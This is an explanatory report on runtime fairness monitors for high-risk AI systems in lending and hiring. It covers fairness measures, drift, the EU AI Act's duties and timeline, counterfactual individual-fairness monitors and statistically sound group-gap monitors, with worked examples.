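# Runtime fairness monitoring of high-risk AI systems: what monitors can detect and what they miss

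## What a runtime fairness monitor is, and which systems it would watch

A runtime fairness monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs and decisions while the system is in use, and reports on a stated fairness property. A bank that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model could run a monitor alongside it. The monitor would check each application and decision as it came in, and would warn staff if, for example, the acceptance rate for women had dropped well below the rate for men. Interest in these monitors comes partly from the European Union's AI Act, which places its fullest set of duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment.

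Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, formally define a monitor as a function that takes the sequence of outcomes so far and returns an interval that should contain the true value of the fairness measure with high probability. The monitor only observes, so any change to a decision, such as who gets a loan, is up to whoever reads its warning. A program that also overrides decisions to keep the measure within a target range is an enforcer or "shield", of the kind that *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) develops.

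### How it differs from a test and from an audit

Developers who test for fairness usually do so before release, by running the model on a fixed set of past records and comparing the results across groups. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two open-source toolkits for this, give a result for only one moment, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The same paper cites a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for systems going into production, which includes a test for inclusion before release but no fairness test among its seven monitoring tests. Developers could go further by proving mathematically before release that the model is fair for every possible input. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) consider this out of reach for many realistic systems, because the models are complex and the range of possible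 inputs is very large.

Audits tend to find unfairness only after a system has been in use for years and has already done harm, as Baumeister and colleagues point out. In a well-known audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined predictions made in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant in a US criminal case will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Baumeister and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm once it has enough evidence of unfairness. The system will still make some unfair decisions before then, but the aim is to reduce their number. The monitor treats the model as a black box, so a bank could use it on a model bought from a vendor without any say in how the vendor trained that model. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues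 (2026) have since found serious shortcomings in existing monitoring tools when applied to lending, hiring and criminal justice, and in *FairMon* they present a tool built for these cases.

A monitor can give an early warning, but it has less evidence to draw on than a test before release. A tester can feed the model any input and use old records with known outcomes, whereas a monitor gets data only from the people who apply, in the order they apply, and cannot run the same month twice. Monitoring is therefore a useful addition to testing before release but a poor substitute for it.

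Some commercial products fall between an audit and a monitor that updates with every decision. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recomputes its bias metrics on each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when a metric's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes keeping a running total of small excesses across windows, so a modest gap that persists for a year can trigger an alert even if no single window would.

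### Five measures and one bank

"Fair" has several meanings in this literature, and a monitor can check only a definition that someone has written down. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the bank accepts an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay the loan, and G is the applicant's group. The definitions of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds follow *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026).

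*Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides. In practice a monitor tolerates a gap up to some chosen size. The *disparate impact ratio* uses the same two rates but divides them, here with the less favoured group on top, so that a value of 1 means parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

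Neither measure takes any account of who would repay. *Equal opportunity* does, by comparing acceptance rates only among people who would:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Equalized odds* adds the same requirement for people who would not repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

*Individual fairness* drops the groups altogether and requires that similar people receive similar decisions. In its simplest form, for any two applicants x and x′ and a model f:

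D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between applicants, D is a distance between decisions (or scores), and L limits how far apart two decisions may be for a given distance between the applicants. The choice of d, D and L is the fairness contract. Most of the difficulty is in choosing d, because somebody has to decide whether two applicants with the same income and different postcodes count as similar, which the formula does not specify.

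Now take a bank with applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Acceptances | 300 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| People who would repay | 400 | 60 |
| Acceptances among them | 240 (60%) | 30 (50%) |
| People who would not repay | 600 | 140 |
| Acceptances among them | 60 (10%) | 10 (7.1%) |

The demographic parity gap is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The equal opportunity gap is 60% minus 50%, also 10 points. Equalized odds fails by the same 10 points among people who would repay and by 2.9 points among people who would not. The table does not contain enough information to assess individual fairness, which depends on who the applicants are.

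Two of the gaps are the same size by coincidence, but they measure different things. Suppose the bank corrected its model so that it accepted 60% of those in group B who would repay and 10% of those who would not, as in group A. Equalized odds would then hold. But only 30% of group B would repay, against 40% of group A, so group B's acceptance rate would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%, leaving a parity gap of 5 points. The arithmetic can't settle whether that gap is unfair. The table also includes data a real bank would lack, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

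### Why a fair system may not stay fair

The applicants can change while the model stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan write a group's acceptance rate as

r × (acceptance rate among repayers) + (1 − r) × (acceptance rate among non-repayers),

where r is the share of the group who would repay. For group B this gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.071 = 0.20. Suppose a large local employer closes and r in group B falls to 20%. The model has not changed, and it accepts the same proportion of repayers and of non-repayers as before, yet the acceptance rate in group B drops to 15.7%. The parity gap widens to 14.3 points and the ratio falls to 0.52, while the equal opportunity gap stays at 10 points. The opposite case is more awkward for a monitor. If r in group B rose to about 53%, the parity gap would vanish, and a monitor set to watch parity alone would report nothing amiss, although creditworthy people in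 group B would still be 10 points less likely to get a loan than their counterparts in group A.

Asiaee and Aryan prove the general result: if a classifier does better than chance in both groups and satisfies demographic parity at one set of repayment shares, it will violate demographic parity when those shares change, unless the two groups' shares change in one particular proportion. If the classifier satisfied equalized odds before the change, it still does afterward. Both results assume that, within each group, repayers' applications look the same as before, and so do non-repayers'.

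That assumption can fail, and evidence from medicine suggests that it does. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They followed the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, in a cohort totalling 1.74 million operations. The gap between women and men in specificity (the share of patients without a complication whom the model correctly classed as low-risk) widened in all three models. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, the gap could not have changed. The study is exploratory and concerns surgery rather than credit, but it shows that error-rate measures, as well as acceptance rates, can drift.

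Updating a model can also make it more or less fair. Davis and colleagues recalibrated their models whenever the risk estimates became less accurate for the patient population as a whole, which is how hospitals usually maintain such tools. In the readmission model, the updates returned the gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity to about their starting size. In the pneumonia model, the updates left those two gaps unchanged but improved the risk estimates more for men than for women. The gap in the quality of those estimates had narrowed, and the updates widened it again. Men outnumbered women in the data by about ten to one, so updates fitted to all patients were fitted mostly to men. Group B in the lending example, with a sixth of the applicants, would be in a similar position.

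The way a model is used can also change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that organisations often apply a model to a different region, period or institution from the one that supplied its training data. A lender that takes a model built on city applicants into a rural market is in effect using it there without a pre-release test. Cano and colleagues add that a system's past decisions can change its future inputs. For example, if a bank rejects most applicants from one group, fewer people from that group may apply, and those who do may differ from earlier applicants.

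### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

Article 6 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is for the system to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Legislators had in mind cases such as robot-assisted surgery. The second is for the system to have a use listed in Annex III, and a fairness monitor would have the most to check in these systems.

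Point 5(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect fraud, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that scores a person from payment behaviour and income to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Tools that only value the collateral, or only track the bank's exposure after it has granted the loan, are not covered.

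Point 4(a) covers recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes tools that rank CVs, score applicants' answers in an online assessment, or choose which social media users see a job advertisement. The last kind is hard to monitor because the people it disadvantages never apply, so the monitor has no applications from them to read.

Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. Software that schedules interviews qualifies for this exception. But an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems*, and it is hard to see how a lender could score a person's creditworthiness without profiling that person. One of the Commission's exempt examples, a tool that looks for bias in an employer's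 past hiring decisions using anonymised records, is close to a fairness monitor. It is exempt only if it takes no part in current recruitment, so a monitor that flagged live applications to a recruiter would not fit the example. However, a program that only counts acceptances may not be an "AI system" under the Act at all.

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A software firm that sells a scoring model is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer; a bank that builds a model for its own use is both. A credit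 agency may run a scoring system and pass the scores to a lender, and the Commission's guidance treats the agency's system as high-risk even though the lender makes the loan decision. A monitor at the agency would then have data on scores but not loans, while a monitor at the lender would have data on loans but might lack the data behind the scores.

### When the duties apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates.

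The delay happened mainly because many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time and the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. That is a little harsh on fairness monitoring, since the same Regulation extended to deployers of high-risk systems a narrow permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

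Under a less noticed provision that may matter more, the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the duties begin only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider may also keep selling copies of the same model without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep using an old scoring model as long as its design does not change significantly. As the lending example shows, a model can become less fair even when nobody changes it.

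### What the monitor is for

People who favour such monitors disagree about their purpose. Some think a monitor should check each decision and refer doubtful ones to a human overseer. The bank turned away 30 people in group B who would have repaid, and each of them has reason to ask whether a similar applicant got a loan. Others think the monitor should measure the gap between the groups and prove a limit on the measurement's error, which may be large when group B has only 200 applicants. A third group thinks the monitor should supply evidence for a legal judgement about discrimination, which they believe no formula can make. They also disagree about whether the monitor may know who belongs to group B, whether anyone can find out which rejected applicants would have repaid, what monitoring has found on real records, who has to act on a warning, and how much of this the AI Act requires.

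## Checking each decision for a human overseer

The bank in the lending example turned away 30 people in group B who would have repaid. A monitor that compares acceptance rates can show that group B fares worse, but it provides no information about any one of those 30. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor that checks decisions one at a time. For each applicant, it generates similar hypothetical applicants, runs them through the same scoring system, and looks for one whose score differs from the real applicant's by more than it should. A human overseer sees the result before making a decision. The journal version is *Software doping analysis for human oversight* (2025).

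There is a good case for this design. The monitor does not need data on who belongs to which group or who would have repaid, and a bank often has neither. It can flag the very first decision, whereas a gap between acceptance rates shows up only after many decisions. It also gives the overseer a concrete comparison to investigate. Baum, Biewer and colleagues argue in *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account of the same work, that overseers who cannot tell whether a decision was unfair cannot reliably correct it. They also argue that the law requires such tools where nothing else would make oversight effective.

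Recent experiments with language models also suggest that individual cases deserve attention. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models scored the same résumé under eight names. When the models saw only the evaluative sentence from a summary of the résumé, the scores for the eight names spread about twice as widely as when the models read the résumé itself. Differences like these can cancel out in a group average but still keep particular people from getting an interview.

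### Origins in diesel software

The method comes from research on the diesel emissions scandal. European regulators used to test each new car model on a single fixed speed profile, so manufacturers could write software that recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. Researchers call such hidden functions "software doping". One way to look for them is to drive a profile slightly different from the official one. A car without doped software should emit almost the same amount as in the test.

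To make "almost" precise, Biewer and colleagues write a contract that specifies the standard behaviour, how to measure distances between inputs and between outputs, and how far each may deviate from the standard. A computer then searches for a speed profile that breaks the contract. For a 2020 Audi A6, the contract allowed nitrogen oxide emissions to differ by up to 88 mg/km from the 86 mg/km estimated for the official test. The search found a profile with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, 8 mg/km above the allowed maximum. For the 2021 model, 100 searches found no breach. The predictions came from a simple statistical model of recorded drives, and the researchers left testing the suspicious profile in a real car to future work.

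When this is applied to people, an application replaces the speed profile and a score replaces the emissions. There is no standard applicant to compare everyone with, so each real applicant is the reference point for their own check.

### Lipschitz fairness and three objections to it

The usual formula for individual fairness comes from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed it in 2012. Biewer and colleagues call it *Lipschitz fairness*, after a mathematical condition on how steeply a function can rise. With P for the scoring system, and d, D and L as before, it requires for all possible applicants x and x′ that

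D(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Biewer and colleagues have three objections:

- **The limit is a straight line.** If L is large enough to permit a small jump in the score between two nearly identical applicants, it must also permit a proportionally larger jump between applicants who are further apart.
- **The condition covers every possible pair of inputs.** Many of these describe nobody who could exist, and unfairness between two imaginary people harms no one.
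- **Nobody could check it on a live decision.** The monitor would have to compare each applicant with every other possible input.

Their alternative, *func-fairness*, replaces the constant L with a function f that can take any shape. It also applies only to a chosen set of real applicants. For every real applicant x in the set and every possible input x′, it requires that

D(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ f(d(x, x′))

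The fairness contract now consists of d, D and f. Lipschitz fairness is the special case in which f(d) = L · d and the set contains every possible input.

Func-fairness only partly answers these objections. The real applicant's counterpart x′ can still be someone who could not exist. There are also as many possible counterparts as before, and the check is feasible because the search stops after a set time. A monitor could run the same search with a Lipschitz limit. Even the flexible limit is partly a change of notation. A distance need only be symmetric and be zero between identical applicants, so if f(0) = 0, one could treat f(d) as a new distance, set L to 1 and get the same condition. Still, it is useful to separate how alike two people are from how far apart their scores may be.

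### John, Synthia and Synclair

The paper illustrates the first objection with a made-up hiring system. It takes five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills, converts each into a subscore of up to 0.2, and adds the subscores. The distance between two applicants is the square root of the average squared difference between their marks.

John has 0.5 on the first four marks and 0.20 for skills. Synthia, a made-up applicant, is identical except that her skill mark is 0.19. This puts her just below a small step in the skill subscore, so she scores 0.50 and John scores 0.53. The authors assume that this step is fair because the job requires a minimum level of skill.

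The paper then alters the system so that the skill subscore rises from 0.01 at a skill mark of 0.13 to 0.19 at a mark of 0.20. John now scores 0.67, while Synclair, who matches him except for a skill mark of 0.13, scores 0.49. The paper assumes that this larger step is unfair.

| | John and Synthia, original system | John and Synclair, altered system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between applicants | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
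| Difference in scores | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Lipschitz limit with L = 6.7 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Stepwise limit f | 0.037 | 0.126 |

The monitor is meant to permit the step between John and Synthia but flag Synclair. Permitting the step requires L to be about 6.7, but at John's distance from Synclair, that value permits a difference of 0.21, so the monitor would not flag their gap of 0.18. Flagging Synclair would require L to be below about 5.75, and the monitor would then flag Synthia too.

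They therefore propose a limit in steps:

- f(d) = 0.001 + 8d, for distances up to 0.01
- f(d) = 0.001 + 4d, for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
- f(d) = 0.001 + 2d, for distances above 0.1

For John and Synclair, the contract's limit is 0.001 + 4 × 0.0313, or about 0.126. The actual difference exceeds it by 0.054. Dividing −0.054 by 0.126 gives a normalised score of about −0.43, which means the difference is 1.43 times the limit.

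This f is only an illustration, and its limit on score differences falls at the start of each new step. Two applicants at a distance of 0.010 may differ by 0.081 in their scores, but two at a distance of 0.011 may differ by only 0.045. The contract is therefore stricter for people who are slightly less alike, which nobody would choose on purpose. If this can happen in a toy example with five marks, a bank with dozens of variables would need to test its contract carefully before relying on it.

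### How the search works

For each real applicant x, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Start with a copy of x as the current made-up applicant.
2. Change the current made-up applicant to get a new candidate, x′.
3. Run x′ through the scoring system and compute the fairness score F = f(d(x, x′)) − D(P(x), P(x′)), which is the permitted difference minus the actual one.
4. If F is the lowest value so far, store it together with x′.
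5. Decide whether to continue from x′ or from the previous candidate. If x′ has the lower F, continue from x′. If it has a higher F, continue from it only with probability exp(−β × the increase in F).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the time runs out.
7. Divide the lowest F by the permitted difference for that pair. Return the system's decision, this normalised score, and the made-up counterpart with its own score.

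Step 5 is a standard technique called simulated annealing. A search that only moved to lower values of F could get stuck at a candidate that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall. Sometimes accepting a higher value lets the search escape. The number β sets how often this happens. With β = 100, the search accepts a candidate whose F is 0.01 higher about 37% of the time.

Most fairness monitors only read the applications that arrive. This one also has to put its own inputs into the live system, so a bank that buys its model from a vendor would need permission to query it freely, and would have to keep the made-up applicants out of its records. The number of queries could be large. The paper gives no figure for people, but its diesel experiments allowed up to 3,000 candidates per search. At that rate, 4,096 applicants would need about 12 million extra runs, which is trivial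 for a formula with five marks but would take a lot of computation with a large model.

### What the score proves

Func-fairness has to hold for every possible counterpart, so a single counterexample refutes it. Finding Synclair therefore shows that the altered hiring system has breached the contract, whatever else the search may have missed. Biewer and colleagues call the monitor sound because a negative score always indicates a real breach.

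A positive score means only that the search found no breach before time ran out, and a longer search might have found one. The authors warn that the tool must not lead overseers to think it has proved a decision fair.

They suggest that a positive score shows how far an applicant is from unfair treatment, but the published algorithm cannot measure that distance. The search starts with a copy of the applicant, for whom F equals f(0), or 0.001 under the stepwise limit, and it stores only lower values. The final F therefore cannot exceed 0.001, however well the system treats the applicant. Synthia's F is about 0.007, so the monitor would never report her as John's closest case. Minimising the normalised score instead would probably fix this.

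Even a negative score proves only a breach of the contract, not unfairness. The counterpart may have a combination of marks that no real person would have, or there may be a good reason for the difference. Some false alarms are acceptable because a competent overseer is expected to recognise them, whereas nobody can correct an unfair decision that the monitor failed to flag.

### A hypothetical admissions office

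Biewer and colleagues imagine a university that scores applicants to a PhD programme on the ranking of their last university, their grades, and a standardised test. An employee rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. The monitor gives her three warnings, whereas without it she would have to check all 4,096 applications for signs of unfairness herself.

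In one example, Alexa's score is low enough for rejection. A made-up counterpart who differs only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers scores well above the threshold. The employee looks into this and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. The monitor, which had no data on race, detected the strange jump in scores, and the employee worked out what might explain it.

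The other two warnings concern applicants whom the system may have scored too generously. One has an average score despite poor grades and 13% on the test, so the employee rejects him. The other has a top score while his counterpart has an average one, but he would have passed the first stage with either score, so the warning doesn't change the decision. A warning can therefore count against an applicant as well as in their favour.

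All of these cases were invented, so three warnings in 4,096 doesn't indicate how many a real system would produce. The rate would depend heavily on what the monitor checks, which in this example is scores. If it checked final decisions, as it would have to at a bank that records only "accept" or "reject", everyone just above or below the threshold would have a near-identical counterpart on the other side, and the monitor could flag all of them.

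### Made-up counterparts or real ones

Biewer and colleagues decided against comparing applicants only with each other, because this would reveal Alexa's case only if an applicant from the next university down had the same grades and test result.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that compares each new decision with every earlier one. If it finds earlier applicants within a fixed distance of the new one who received a clearly different decision, it raises an alarm and lists them for human experts to examine. Gupta and colleagues think a system may be acceptable even if it would mistreat some possible pair of people, as long as no such pair turns up.

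That seems too lenient towards the system. If Alexa lost her place because of a quirk in the scoring, she has a complaint whether or not her counterpart exists. But Clemont has practical advantages. Every counterpart is a real person, so the overseer doesn't have to wonder whether such a person could exist. Clemont's search is also exact, so if it finds nothing, there is no breach among the decisions so far. It doesn't need to query the model, but it must keep every past application. For models with more than 350 million parameters, the search took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

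Clemont is also more developed. Gupta and colleagues ran it on standard image-recognition and fairness data sets, and it detected breaches in all but a few of the fairness cases. Models trained to treat similar inputs alike did better but still produced a considerable number of breaches. Clemont's main weakness is that it can't raise an alarm until the second person in a pair applies, because the first has nobody to be compared with. By then, the first person may have been rejected months earlier. An organisation with a long record of past applications could use Clemont for most comparisons and made-up applicants to fill the gaps.

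### Limits the authors acknowledge

The largest difficulty is choosing a suitable contract, which Biewer and colleagues call an open research problem. They offer no default. Alexa's warning depends on treating neighbouring places in the ranking as nearly equivalent. Someone who thought each place reflected a real difference in quality would set a larger distance between them, and the warning could disappear. The choice is therefore partly moral, and Biewer and colleagues want public authorities and certifiers to help make sure that organisations choose well.

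*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a narrower test that avoids this problem. It neutralises the details in an application that stand in for a protected attribute, scores the application again and measures the change. The test needs no measure of distance between people, but someone still has to decide which details to neutralise. In Alexa's case, an auditor who did not think of the university ranking as a stand-in for race would have found nothing.

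The monitor also detects only unfairness that the scoring system introduces. It treats applicants' test marks as accurate, even if the test underestimates some applicants' ability. It cannot detect when the overseer misreads a fair score or makes a biased decision.

The monitor does not measure group unfairness either. Suppose a system took off a few points for each step down the university ranking. No two similar applicants would get very different scores, so the monitor would give no warning, yet a group whose members mostly attended low-ranked universities would do badly. The monitor's designers suggest logging its results and checking whether it flags some groups more often than others. That would help with cases like Alexa's but not with this one, since there would be no warnings to count. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework whose authors include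 two of the monitor's designers, separates the layer of oversight that corrects single outputs as they occur from the layer that looks for problems such as group unfairness across many decisions.

Rejected applicants who saw their counterparts could also game the system by copying whatever small change would have raised their score. The paper therefore suggests restricting access to the results. The drawback is that someone like Alexa would need the same comparison to contest her rejection.

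The paper presents the monitor with a toy example and does not claim that it is ready for use. It describes plans to build the monitor into a real system and to study people making hiring decisions with and without it. Neither seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), tested a different kind of tool, a dashboard of fairness metrics, on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers.

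### When the scoring system is a language model

The monitor's guarantee depends on the same application always getting the same score, which often doesn't happen with language models. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most likely next word, but even this does not guarantee identical output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Rounding means that a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible words are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

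*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, at temperatures above zero, such numerical variation has little effect on words with a probability close to 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The least stable scores therefore probably belong to borderline applicants, for whom a small difference can decide the outcome.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) measured how much scores varied when three language models scored the same short answers repeatedly. For the most stable model, scores averaged over several runs were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 72% of the time on average. Variation like this would do little harm to a comparison of group averages, but Biewer and colleagues' monitor depends on individual scores.

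With such a model, a negative score no longer proves a breach. Even comparing an applicant with an exact copy of themselves could falsely show a breach, since the stepwise limit allows a difference of only 0.001. The search adds to the problem because it keeps the most extreme of many comparisons, which tends to select flukes. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of a false breach, 300 comparisons would produce at least one about 95% of the time.

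Biewer and colleagues give a broader definition, from their work on diesel software, for systems with several possible outputs. For any two similar inputs, each possible output of either one must be similar to a possible output of the other. The fairness monitor does not use this definition, which would not suit language models well because it ignores probabilities. A system would pass even if one applicant had a 99% chance of a high score and a near-identical applicant had a 1% chance, because both could get either a high or a low score.

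Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a better starting point. They collect many outputs for the original input and many for a changed version. They then compare how similar the original outputs are to one another with how similar they are to the outputs for the changed version. To see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one, they repeatedly shuffle the outputs between the two sets. The result is a p-value, so the monitor would now provide statistical evidence instead of proof.

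Their test would need two changes to work here. It checks whether the two sets of outputs differ at all, but a fairness contract permits some difference, so the monitor should test whether the gap exceeds the limit. Repeating the test for every candidate counterpart would also take a lot of computation, since 20 outputs for each of 3,000 candidates means 60,000 runs per applicant. The monitor could instead use single scores to find one suspicious counterpart, then score that counterpart and the real applicant afresh many times. Because the search would not use the fresh scores, its tendency to pick out flukes would not bias the final test. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) already does something similar in tests on existing CVs. It adds a single demographic signal to a CV, scores it again, and judges the effect against the variation between repeated runs.

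Some effects will still be too small to distinguish from noise. In the résumé-screening tests reported in *Beyond the Name* (2026), any common effect of ethnic background on the score was below 0.13 points out of 100.

CVs also make the contract harder to write. The toy hiring system uses five marks, so the distance between two applicants is simple arithmetic, but there is no such formula for two pages of text. Gupta and colleagues handle a similar problem with images by using a second AI model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measuring the distance between the lists. With CVs, any bias in that second model would carry over into the monitor's measure of similarity. The monitor would also have to write believable CVs for its made-up applicants.

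Some developers check each response without comparing it with others. Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, have a second language model check each response against 15 ethical guidelines and a third rewrite any response that fails. All eight configurations they tested ended with approved responses, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the rewriting continued until the checker approved. The checker receives only the response, without the request that led to it. It can catch a rejection letter that insults an applicant's background, but it could not have caught the unfairness between John and Synclair, which appears only when the score of 0.49 is compared with the score of 0.67.

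## Measuring gaps between groups with known error

A scoring system can pass every check on individual decisions and still treat a group badly, as the university ranking example showed. Some researchers therefore want the monitor to compare groups. The monitor updates its estimate of a gap, such as the demographic parity gap, after every decision and gives an interval that should contain the true gap with a stated probability.

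To measure the parity gap, such a monitor needs only each applicant's group and the decision. It doesn't require a fairness contract or permission to query the model, and it works the same way whether the decisions come from a formula, a language model or a human loan officer. A language model's scores can vary from one run to the next without causing a problem, because that variation becomes part of the acceptance rate. The interval also discourages staff from reading too much into a gap that could be due to chance.

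*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) presented an early version, a Python library that checks a program's decisions against a fairness requirement while the program is in use, when the people it decides on may differ from those in its training data. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2023 conference paper, extended the idea to processes in which one event affects the next. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of that work in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*. Cano and colleagues survey the field and reduce the problem to tossing coins. Each group is a coin, an acceptance is heads, and the gap is the difference between the two coins' chances of heads.

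### A running average and its error

Take one group first. Let x_t be 1 if the bank accepts the group's t-th applicant and 0 if it does not. The monitor stores the acceptance rate so far, R, and updates it after each decision:

R_t = (x_t + (t − 1) · R_{t−1}) / t

As a description of the past, R_t has no error, since it is just the share of applicants whom the bank accepted. Error comes in when the monitor uses R_t to estimate p, the underlying probability that the system accepts an applicant from this group. If p is constant and the decisions are independent of each other, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

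P(|R_t − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2tε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error that the bank is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

The monitor reports R_t ± ε. With δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, ε is about 0.043, so an observed acceptance rate of 30% means the underlying rate is probably between 25.7% and 34.3%.

To measure a gap, the monitor computes such an interval for each group and subtracts one from the other. The two errors add up, and so do the two chances of being wrong, so each group's interval has to use δ/2 for the gap to have an overall error probability of δ.

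### Looking once and looking every day

This formula makes the monitor pointwise sound, meaning that the interval is probably right at any one moment chosen in advance. A bank that checks the monitor every morning and acts on the first worrying result has not chosen its moment in advance, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. The bank needs uniform soundness, which means that with probability 1 − δ the interval is right at all moments at once, including future ones, so staff can check it as often as they like.

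Henzinger and colleagues prove that a pointwise monitor can fail even in the simplest case, a fair coin. If the tosses go on forever, the monitor is certain to give a wrong interval at some point, because chance swings in the running average shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. For δ = 0.05, however, the key inequality in their proof holds only after about 10¹⁷ tosses, which is too many to matter to a bank in practice.

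In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) imitated an auditor who collects a batch of decisions, runs an ordinary significance test, and repeats this until a test finds unfairness. The intended false-alarm rate was between 1% and 10%, but the actual rate was far higher. In the few cases where this auditor detected real unfairness faster than the paper's own method, the auditor's false-alarm rate was around 50%.

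Cano and colleagues give a uniformly sound error for the running average:

ε = √(1.1 · (2 · ln(π · ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

At t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this error is about 0.094, more than twice the pointwise error of 0.043. Reducing it to 0.043 would take about five times as many decisions.

The formula comes from dividing δ carefully over time. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky gave each moment its own share of δ. If the share halves with each decision, the interval for one group never gets narrower than ±59 points, which is useless. Shares that shrink with the square of t work much better. Henzinger and colleagues divide time into longer and longer stretches and give each stretch a share. They call the improvement exponential, which is true of how one term in the formula grows, but the practical benefit is modest. Compared with the square-of-t method, the error falls from 0.095 to 0.094 at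 1,000 decisions and from 0.0040 to 0.0032 at a million.

### How many decisions a monitor needs

Suppose the bank wants to know its parity gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, at one chosen moment. Each group can contribute 2.5 points of error and gets half of δ, so the number of decisions needed per group is

t = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 3,500

The uniform formula gives about 16,600 decisions. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of decisions, so measuring the gap to within 1 point would take 25 times as many.

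If one group makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 26,500 decisions in all. Only about 1,300 of them concern the smaller group, whose acceptance rate is uncertain by 4.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for the larger group. A bank with 1,000 applications a month would need more than two years to make that many decisions.

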